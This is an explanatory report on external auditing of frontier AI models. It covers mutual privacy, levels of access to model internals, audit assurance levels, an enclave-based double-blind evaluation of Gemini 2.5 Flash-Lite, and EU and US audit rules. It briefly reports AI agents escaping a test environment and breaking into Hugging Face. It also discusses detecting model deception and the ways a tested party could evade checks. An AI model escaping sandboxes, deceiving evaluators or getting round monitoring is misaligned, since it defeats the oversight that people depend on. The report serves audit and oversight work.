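A safe harbour needs almost no mature technology, since it protects researchers who test a public chatbot from an ordinary account and never touch the weights. A law that overrides companies' refusals depends more on such technology and is riskier if it covers models. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement for outside evaluations could seriously compromise model security. The act that Beers and Toner cite avoids this problem because it covers social media data, where their evidence was strongest.

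### Mutual privacy as a requirement

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an evaluation of a proprietary model is only effective if it protects the secrets of both sides, which they call mutual privacy. They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model owner M wants to hide from the evaluator E, and let R_E be the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same two sets with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

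P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ stands for what two sets have in common, and ∅ is the empty set. In words, each side needs something the other wants to hide.

A model's owner may want to hide its weights, architecture, training methods, the way it searches for an answer, and its training data, which might contain personal information or invite copyright claims. Evaluators have a use for most of this. For example, GPT-4 once impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, but this is less impressive if its training data contained many such drawings of animals. Without seeing the training data, a biology evaluator also has difficulty telling whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it.

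The second overlap is less obvious, because the company doesn't need to read the 1,000 biology prompts. But it wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting whatever it receives, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the testing. A safe harbour gives the company another reason to watch, because if it has promised not to punish testing within certain bounds, it will want to know that the testing stayed within them.

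Bucknall and colleagues surveyed existing methods and found that evaluators' secrets were less protected than companies' secrets. Most proposals let the company see the whole audit. The researchers attribute part of this imbalance to bargaining power. Outside evaluations are voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse without consequence.

They recommend giving evaluators the probabilities behind a model's words, which make results more precise for the same number of prompts, and an identifier for the exact version under test. The identifier could be an arbitrary number that reveals nothing about the model, which makes it a cheap first step. For the longer term, they suggest three ways to protect both sides:

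- A neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the company would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could prove to an evaluator that the company is not logging its prompts. They knew of no work on this.
- Secure hardware looked promising to them but was at an early stage.

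Some people would object that evaluations get worse when evaluators keep their methods secret from the company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped an outside evaluator, ARC (now called METR), find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of this benefit from deeper access and more information about the model, and that independence may be worth the extra work of rediscovering what the company already knows. A company could also comment on the methods after the test, but the evaluator would then have revealed methods it might want to use again.

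The word "necessary" in their title is harder to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK and US government institutes have found safety problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed. A developer that wants to find its own flaws has little reason to misuse the tests, so this kind of testing can succeed on trust. The case for mutual privacy is much stronger when a bad result would harm the company, for instance if a regulator could use the score to delay a release.

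### Reaching a model's internals from a distance

Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they see only a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare this to doing biology without a microscope in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI). They argue that a model can behave differently in each setting where people use it, so no set of prompts covers everything it might do. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal activity may find a dangerous ability or hidden trigger that the prompts did not bring out.

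They distinguish four levels of access: black-box; grey-box, which reveals some internals, such as the activity of particular layers; "de facto white-box", which lets evaluators run any process on the model without copying its weights; and white-box, which is complete. They do not call for full access in every test, because overt bias can show up in a model's answers, but they write that detecting deception and power-seeking requires examining its internals.

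A later experiment broadly supports this division. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many of the model's layers they could see, how many queries they could make and how large the auditing network was. They tried three tasks:

- To measure how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals.
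- To catch a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the first hidden layer that the auditor gained was crucial, and further layers added little.

When the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not trained on, more access did not always help, but a larger auditing network did. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, so only the third gives much evidence about language models. Its results suggest that an evaluator looking for deception might need far less than full access, which would make it easier for a company to agree to an audit. None of the tasks tested for dangerous knowledge.

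Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises, where it is easier to stop anyone from taking the weights. They think this cannot feasibly be a general requirement yet, because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until such a body exists, they propose voluntary visits and remote evaluations.

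For remote evaluations, they list 12 ways things could go wrong and rate each on the attacker's capability and on how deliberate the act would have to be. An employee who accidentally posts an access key online gets the lowest rating on both scales, and a government that breaks in to steal the weights gets the highest. The company itself is not the attacker in any of the 12, whether by reading the evaluator's tests or by substituting a safer model, though they discuss swapped models later. Their list supports Bucknall and colleagues' complaint that proposals tend to neglect the evaluator's side.

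They sort the safeguards by the five parts of structured transparency. Enclaves would hide the weights, digital fingerprints would reveal a swapped model, and permanent logs would record who ran what. They also suggest limiting the connection speed. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy the 2,000 gigabytes of weights estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model. Contracts, confidentiality training and data breach rehearsals would back up the technology, provided they did not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

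They consider enclaves the most promising way to hide the weights but say that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. That was too cautious for models that fit on one chip, since Rajore and colleagues had already run one with 7 billion parameters in an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in Amazon's enclaves. There are known attacks on enclaves, but the paper points out that an attestation covers the exact software version, so an evaluator can refuse a version with a known flaw.

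The bigger difficulty is that "de facto white-box" access conflicts with the way enclaves keep secrets, because the company has to review every program that can read the weights, and people who study a model's internals usually write a new program after each experiment. Tlaie and Farrell suggest differential privacy to stop evaluators from inferring the model's structure from the results, but its noise is designed to hide people's data rather than a model's structure. They do not describe a trial of these safeguards together.

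### AVERI's levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a short summary of its plans, the institute aims to help set standards and does not perform audits, although its staff later took part in the Gemini test.

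Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information about AI systems is not enough, because many details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. The public also has reason to doubt companies that check their own work. In other industries, independent auditors see confidential material and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say AI should do the same, with audits of whole companies as well as their models.

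They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal version that no outsider has tested. It may also relax a filter the week after the audit. An enclave test, however secure, has the same limitation if it covers only one set of weights on one day.

To show how much trust an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels:

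| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with the option to turn safety filters off, and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
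| 3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought Level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, Level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Existing practice was well behind these goals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often had only black-box access and were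 given days instead of weeks to work.

Privacy technology has a modest role at the lower levels. A Level 1 auditor runs private tests through an API, which exposes the prompts to the company. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without consent, and suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the tests. For deeper access, they call for secure test environments that also stop the company from watching, but many of their examples are older business methods, such as having an auditor work on the premises or on a monitored laptop, or dividing the most sensitive facts among members of a team. Bucknall and Trager are among the paper's many contributors, yet its recommended minimum still relies on a promise to protect the evaluator's prompts.

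At Levels 3 and 4, auditors must also find out whether the company is hiding something, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss as the "Volkswagen problem". An enclave can show which software ran on a given chip, but not that the company has no other model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rewards for whistleblowers, records that account for a company's use of computing power, and data diodes, which let information leave a data centre but not enter it. They also list confidential evaluation at scale as a research priority.

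The plan is weakest on funding and standards. Companies usually pay their own auditors, and the paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. It requires Level 3 auditors to be paid from another source but does not specify one. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* similarly criticizes the plan for not settling who will do the audits and on what basis. Audits also need standards to check against, and Brundage and colleagues admit that existing regulations contain few substantive ones, so an auditor could certify that a company had followed its own weak policy.

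### Technology, law or a profession

The proposals differ on what is missing partly because they address different kinds of audit. Beers and Toner's typical auditor has a question about a company's data and needs legal backing to get it answered. Bucknall and colleagues are concerned with evaluators whose tests are secret, and Tlaie and Farrell with researchers who want to look inside a model. Both kinds of auditor need better technology. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a whole company, including its meeting notes and interviews with its staff. Encryption does little to protect an interview, so that work calls for trained people with a duty of confidentiality, as in accounting.

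Perfect enclaves alone would not stop a company from refusing an audit or offering only the version of its model with safeguards. With accreditation alone, auditors would still have to wait for an invitation. A law alone would achieve more, because the company would have to admit an auditor, who could work on its premises under contract. The weights would be fairly safe there, but the company could still read the auditor's prompts. Law therefore seems to matter most for whether an audit happens, and technology for whether the auditor can use the same secret test again.

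In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They were skilled and already on site, so neither a larger auditing profession nor a better enclave would have lifted the limits on their questions. An enclave might have let them query the model safely, but OpenAI would still have had to agree.

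Brundage and colleagues warn that a law alone could encourage corner-cutting if it demanded more audits than qualified people can carry out. They suggest that governments first require audits of the AI they buy for fields such as health and defence, so that the number of auditors can grow with demand. They also want a safe harbour only for auditors who follow agreed rules. If a dispute arose, it could be settled afterwards whether the auditor had followed them, so the company would not have to watch every test. This would ease the conflict between safe harbours and secret prompts.

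Short of a law, they propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Beers and Toner's claim about "conclusive excuses" would then have practical consequences, because a company could not easily cite secrecy to justify a refusal if a safe method existed for the test. However, a company that never hired an auditor would get no adverse report.

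## The 2026 double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models. Google did not see the evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights. Google called this a double-blind evaluation, a different use of the term from drug trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

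In the announcement, Isaac and colleagues described the pilot as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The participants' technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, describes an earlier test in which MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, ran encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google Cloud enclave. The August pilot was new because it kept secret both the weights of a commercial language model and test prompts that another organisation wanted to keep using.

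### Who supplied what

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. OpenMined supplied PySyft, which handled the submission, approval and running of each side's code. AVERI, the auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, ran the first evaluation. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

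AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests in 12 categories. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for its official test, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Even private prompts are exposed when someone sends them to a company's model, so for the pilot MLCommons used a reserve that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

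AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and judged them. MLCommons therefore had to trust AVERI with the questions, but neither had to show them to Google. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the answers either, which matters because an answer often reveals the question, as when a model explains why it won't help make a nerve agent.

Google probably knew much of what the test would look for but not the prompts, which seems reasonable for a safety test. Members of MLCommons' working groups, including AVERI's representatives, defined each hazard and wrote the rules for what counts as a violation. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google and Google DeepMind among the working group participants. The prompts came from suppliers under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them broadly with the groups.

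The organisations had other ties. Fifteen of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, and one of them, Andrew Trask, also belongs to OpenMined. Google was also an early funder of PySyft. AVERI and the Singapore institute had their own secrets to protect, which gave them a reason to examine the set-up critically.

### Checking a computer that belongs to someone else

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider they do not fully trust. Trask and colleagues divide these customers' concerns into privacy, since the provider might read their data, and veracity, since it might run a different program from the one requested and return false results.

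Encrypted memory protects privacy. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys held only in the encrypted memory.

Attestation addresses veracity and uses a different key. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip signs a set of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single character of a file produces a completely different hash.

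A genuine signature does not protect the data if someone can change the software after the chip has signed its report. If the enclave allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the signing and replace the program. Enclaves therefore run cut-down versions of ordinary software, with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and with tight limits on outgoing messages. The whole stack, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, is called the trusted computing base. A flaw in any layer could expose the data, so the evaluator needs to know exactly what is running, which takes three steps.

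In the first step, measurement, each layer of software computes the hash of the next one before handing over control. If a dishonest operator added a line to PySyft that copied out the prompts, the layer below would hash the altered file before starting it, and the wrong hash would appear in the signed report. The operator could alter that lower layer to hide the change, but the layer below it would record that alteration, and so on down to the processor.

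At start-up the enclave also generates a new key pair and puts the public key in the report. The evaluator uses that key to set up the encrypted channel for the prompts. This prevents an operator from showing the evaluator a genuine report from a trustworthy enclave while secretly sending the prompts to another computer.

Reproducible builds are the next step, because a fingerprint alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not which one. A build turns source code into the file that runs. Two people who build the same code often get slightly different files, for example because the tools insert the time of the build. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file with an identical fingerprint. An evaluator without the engineers to do this can rely on somebody else's rebuild,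 and one honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a swap.

Finally, each party verifies the report for itself before sending any data. It checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the fingerprints match the ones it expects, and that the report contains a random number it has just chosen. Without the random number, an operator could replay an old report from when the expected software was running.

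Nobody outside the chip makers can do this for the lowest layer, the processor's own firmware, because it is closed-source. Trask and colleagues consider this a minor concession. The evaluator already relies on the same manufacturer for the signature, and can refuse any firmware older than a chosen version. Every customer's processor also runs the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. That last argument doesn't cover a manufacturer that helps the operator, so the paper guarantees only that a breach would require the two to collude.

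### From one user to two

All of this protects one customer from the cloud provider. A double-blind evaluation has two customers who also need protection from each other.

Two millionaires can use an enclave to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two bank balances, announces who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances. Either of them can start the enclave, since neither can change the program without changing its fingerprint. The enclave does the same job as secure multi-party computation, but relies on hardware instead of mathematics.

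The method works only if both millionaires can read the whole program. In an evaluation, both sides supply code as well as data, and some of that code may be secret, such as the company's inference code, which runs the model. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute read each other's code, which did no harm in a test of GPT-2.

### Hiding code without hiding where the data goes

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that a secret program is made of smaller functions, which are made of even smaller ones. At the bottom are operations such as adding two tables of numbers, which open-source libraries like PyTorch and JAX provide. The company's secret is how it combines them.

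A company can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code. The two sides agree on a list of operations the hidden code may call, none of which can use a network or leave data where something else could send it out. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list, and the enclave passes on an attested statement that the code complies. The evaluator reads the visible code and relies on the statement for the rest.

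Suppose the visible part of a company's program loads the weights, passes 1,000 biology prompts to a hidden function and returns the answers to the evaluator. The hidden function contains a few hundred lines of multiplications and additions. If the company added a command there to open an internet connection, the check would fail. If the check passed, the evaluator would know that the prompts couldn't leave through the hidden code, without learning how the model works.

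The evaluator can black out its own code too, but that is a greater risk to the company. The evaluator receives the result its code produces, so the code could steal data without a network connection. For example, it could copy some of the weights into what looks like a table of scores. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allow-list must therefore exclude operations that leak intellectual property. They don't explain how to recognise these operations, and copying numbers is an ordinary one. A simpler defence is to limit the size of the result. A thousand pass-or-fail marks fit into 125 bytes, while the weights take up billions.

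The allow-list also doesn't check whether the hidden code does what the company claims. A function made entirely of permitted arithmetic could make the model refuse more often than the version on sale does. The evaluator's score would then be misleading, even though the guarantee about where its prompts went was accurate.

### The seven steps and the machine

With these pieces, Trask and colleagues propose the following procedure:

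1. The company prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
3. Each side uses PySyft to ask the enclave for a signed report on its software.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to write code against. For an ordinary language model they can skip this and name a standard interface.
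5. Each side uploads its real code, blacked out where necessary, and its secret assets.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, with the statement about the allow-list, and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose beforehand.

Unlike in the 2024 test, where the real assets moved only after both sides had approved the code, the secrets here are already in the enclave during the review. Both sides therefore depend on PySyft to keep them untouched until the second approval, which makes the check in step 3 more important than it looks.

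The pilot ran in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that lets organisations compute on their combined data without showing it to each other. The machine had an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine, and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google's own model-serving software ran inside and communicated with other programs on the same machine without using a network.

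Google streamed in the weights uncompressed, so the choice of machine gave outsiders a rough upper limit on the model's size. If the whole model sat on the graphics chip at two bytes per parameter, it had fewer than 40 billion parameters. This is a small instance of the bundling problem, though an evaluator could hardly have run the model without learning something similar.

For the cost in speed, the paper relies on NVIDIA's figure of under 5% and gives no timings from the pilot itself.

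### Where the pilot fell short of the design

The announcement says that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts and the model stay private to their owners. In their paper, Trask and colleagues list three ways the pilot didn't meet the standard they had set out.

The most serious limitation is that the allow-list can only cover operations from open libraries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also uses functions that Google wrote. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering work for this project. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the allow-list could not cover the uninspected part. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. The paper does not record whether the Singapore institute was also asked to accept it.

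For the evaluators, such a gap is most serious in inference code, because that code has to handle every prompt in readable form. The design's new idea for making secret code safe to run was therefore only partly applied there.

Evaluators also could not fully verify the operating system. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. Evaluators could confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had published, but had to trust Google about what went into it.

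Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, whereas the design has each party check the report independently, without a central service.

| What the evaluator relies on | In the design | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, graphics chip and firmware | The chip makers | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Operating system | Anyone who rebuilds it from source | Google, whose build process outsiders validated |
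| Check of the attestation report | The evaluator itself | Google's services |
| Hidden inference code | The allow-list | Google, for the functions it could not reveal |
| Weights being those of the real product | No mechanism | Google |

The last row is a gap in the design as well as the pilot, as it was in the 2024 test. When a model is already on sale, an evaluator could easily check for a swap by sending some of AILuminate's public practice prompts to both the enclave and Google's ordinary API and comparing the answers. The answers would not match perfectly, because the API may run on different hardware or add its own filters, but a much more cautious model would stand out. The paper does not mention such a comparison.

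### When the company under test owns the computer

The case for enclaves depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker having little reason to collude. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators were hiding their prompts from.

Owning the building would not by itself have helped Google much, because Intel's processor encrypts the memory and Google's engineers don't have the key. If AVERI had checked Intel's signature itself, on an operating system that it could rebuild and that ran only code it could read or verify, Google would have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help to cheat.

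Because of the three gaps, Google, the company with something to gain from cheating, could in principle have done so without a chip maker's help. It could have issued a false verification for a machine that wasn't an enclave, and AVERI would have sent its prompts there. It could also have built an operating system with a hidden way to send data out, or put a recording function into the inference code that AVERI couldn't inspect. Without the gaps, a chip maker would have had to cheat too.

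There is no sign that Google forged an attestation to get the benchmark prompts, and it would have been a strange risk to take. Google sells the same service to customers with far more valuable secrets, and a forgery would be deliberate fraud that several engineers would know about. Google would have gained only some prompts from a safety benchmark, for a model that was about to become obsolete.

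Accidents are a more realistic worry, and the pilot clearly protects against them better than a contract does. Under a no-logging promise, one forgotten setting can leave a copy of the prompts on a company server, and someone may later add it to a training set. Trask and colleagues put particular weight on such inadvertent leaks. In the enclave, a forgotten log would normally sit in encrypted storage and become unreadable when the machine shut down. The pilot therefore gave evaluators most of the protection they wanted against mistakes at a large company, but they still had to rely on Google's word that it wouldn't cheat.

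Google took fewer risks than the evaluators. Its weights never left its own cloud, so its only risks came from the evaluators' code and flaws in PySyft. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would send its weights to an enclave on a competitor's computers.

Physical attacks make the choice of host even more important. In 2025, several groups of academic researchers showed that someone who can open a server and attach equipment between its processor and memory can defeat the protections of modern enclaves and, in some cases, obtain the keys that sign attestation reports. The chip makers essentially replied that their products aren't meant to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine.

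Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could physically inspect an enclave's memory and still not recover the data. That is right about somebody who only reads the encrypted contents, but it is too confident given the 2025 attacks. The guards, locked cages and cameras usually cited as protection at large data centres keep out strangers, but in this case the company being tested controlled physical access to the machines.

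Moving the enclave would shift the risk without removing it. If the evaluator hosted it, the evaluator would have physical access to a machine holding the company's weights, which are worth much more than the prompts. A neutral cloud company, such as Microsoft in the 2024 test, has less reason to attack either side, but Google might not regard Microsoft as neutral because the two compete in AI.

Some of the problem is easier to solve. Evaluators could check the chip maker's signature themselves or pay an independent service to do it, and Google could publish a version of the operating system that others can rebuild. Trask and colleagues say they will return to the security improvements and the proprietary functions. With those changes, a host could cheat alone only through physical attacks, which require equipment, skill and a willingness to tamper with its own servers.

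### What the participants published about the results

The pilot tested the safety of a commercial model, but the paper does not report how the model performed. Trask and colleagues describe where the prompts came from and what they were about, but not how many there were, how often the model gave a dangerous answer, or in which categories it did worst. The announcement and OpenMined's account give no scores either. AVERI and MLCommons also published posts about the pilot.

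The paper refers to AILuminate's corpus as version 1.0 in one place and to its hazards and violation criteria as version 1.4 in another, so the benchmark version is not immediately clear. Both numbers may be correct if the prompts are older than the criteria.

It also leaves out operational details that another company would want to know, such as how long the lawyers and security staff took, what broke, and how much staff time the two evaluations needed. The participants do say that the main bottleneck was human work rather than computing.

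Leaving out the scores is defensible in a test of a method, and publishing examples would have spoiled the reserve prompts. But an overall failure rate would have revealed almost no sensitive information. Publishing one would also have shown that an evaluator could report an unwelcome result about a company whose help it needed, which is a large part of the purpose of an outside audit.

The paper's design diagram shows the enclave sending the evaluator only aggregate figures, but in the pilot AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them outside the enclave. This was reasonable for a first attempt, since human judgement is hard to write into a program, and it kept AVERI's scoring method hidden from Google. It also meant that the attestation did not cover the scoring.

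Double-blindness makes a result hard to dispute. If AVERI had announced that the model gave dangerous advice in 8% of cases, Google would have had neither the prompts nor the answers, so it could not have argued that AVERI had judged them too harshly. It also could not have fixed the specific failures. The evaluator can help by reporting results by category, such as whether the model did worse on self-harm than on cyberattacks. For disputes, the enclave could sign and seal a full transcript that a neutral expert would open only if the two sides disagreed, though both would have to trust that expert.

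Hiding the prompts also fails to solve one of the problems that motivated the paper. Trask and colleagues begin with a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the best one. A company could do the same with 27 enclaves without any prompt leaking. The evaluator would have to guard against this by disclosing how many versions it had tested.

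### An old and small model

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was more than a year old when Google announced the pilot. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* dates a preview of the model to June 2025. An updated preview from that September scored 65.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions from experts in many fields. Both scores are from Design for Online's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview 09-2025*, which reposts results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

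By the following summer, the model in the enclave was no longer the newest in its line, which was Google's cheapest. In March, Google had published test results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). In May it launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from the next class up. Even that model ranked only eighth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Digital Applied (2026).

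Calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is generous, because it was not one of the most capable models in August 2026. The term is easier to defend as a description of the kind of asset. Unlike GPT-2's weights, Flash-Lite's were commercially valuable and unavailable to the public, and Google's security and legal staff had to agree to the arrangement. But anybody could already query the model through Google's API, and by then a thief would have gained much less from its weights than from those of an unreleased model.

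The model's age mattered less to AVERI and the Singapore institute because people were still using it, and it is worth knowing whether a cheap chatbot gives advice on self-harm even if it does badly on physics questions. A good result from Flash-Lite on the biology test would not be reassuring, though, because that test measures what the most capable models could help somebody do.

Size is the technical obstacle to repeating the evaluation with a stronger model. Flash-Lite fitted on one chip, but Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to keep growing beyond trillions of parameters. Their next milestone is an enclave that spans many machines with NVIDIA's H100 or newer B200 chips, encrypts the connections between them, and uses deferred execution to hide the model's architecture.

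They also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test advanced models' hacking abilities. If a model tampered with its weights or with the sandbox around it, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the machine would stop at once. The mechanism in their paper does not quite do this. It measures each layer of software as it loads, but a program can change after the chip has signed the report, as their example of the administrator who logs in later shows. To catch such tampering, an enclave would have to keep measuring itself while the model ran and shut down if the measurements changed.

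## Why audits of frontier models rarely use these methods

The Gemini pilot has not changed how outsiders normally examine frontier models. Most send prompts through the company's API, under a contract that may bar the company from logging the prompts or training on them. According to Trask and colleagues, a few evaluators with close ties to the company receive the weights for deeper tests, such as steering the model by altering its internal activity.

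Government institutes can get access to models before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. The first is automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff move to the second tier and spend another week or two devising attacks for that model and having experts probe it by hand. The third takes several weeks and can include studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than with an internet search.

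The US government also runs voluntary reviews of advanced models. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 set a 30-day review period before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and industry objected. Officials finished the review framework by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

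### The rules on outside auditors

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, publishes the part of the code that covers these models online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The European Commission's powers to demand information, access to models or a recall begin on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

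A company that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agrees to test its model and to have outside evaluators test it too. The company may skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. The code treats evaluators as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. Read strictly, this would exclude an auditing firm that earns most of its income from one developer.

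On paper, evaluators get generous access. If the risk warrants it, they should see the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. After release, the company gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. It can do this through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights.

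The code relies on the company's promises to protect the biology evaluator's 1,000 prompts. In the main round of tests, before release, the company may not store or analyse prompts or answers without the evaluator's permission. When it gives access after release, it may use the evaluator's results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train on the prompts or answers without permission. The ban on analysis goes further than an ordinary zero-retention deal, which can still let automated monitors read the text, but it is no easier for the evaluator to check.

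The code does include privacy technology for other purposes. Companies agree to use "confidential computing as appropriate" on attested hardware to protect unreleased weights from theft while a model is running. The 2024 and 2026 pilots used the same technology. A company following this provision may already run its unreleased models on machines that could also hide an evaluator's prompts, but the code's passages on outside evaluators do not mention enclaves. The code also lists privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor customers' use of a released model.

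OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is voluntary, or "morally binding" in the words quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

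The signatories each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has a standard to check against.

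| | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary |
| What the outsider examines | The model, for each serious type of risk | Whether the company's controls work |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Hired by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing |
| Protection for the auditor's tests | Promises not to store, analyse or train on them without permission | None reported |
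| Privacy technology | Enclaves, to guard unreleased weights | None reported |

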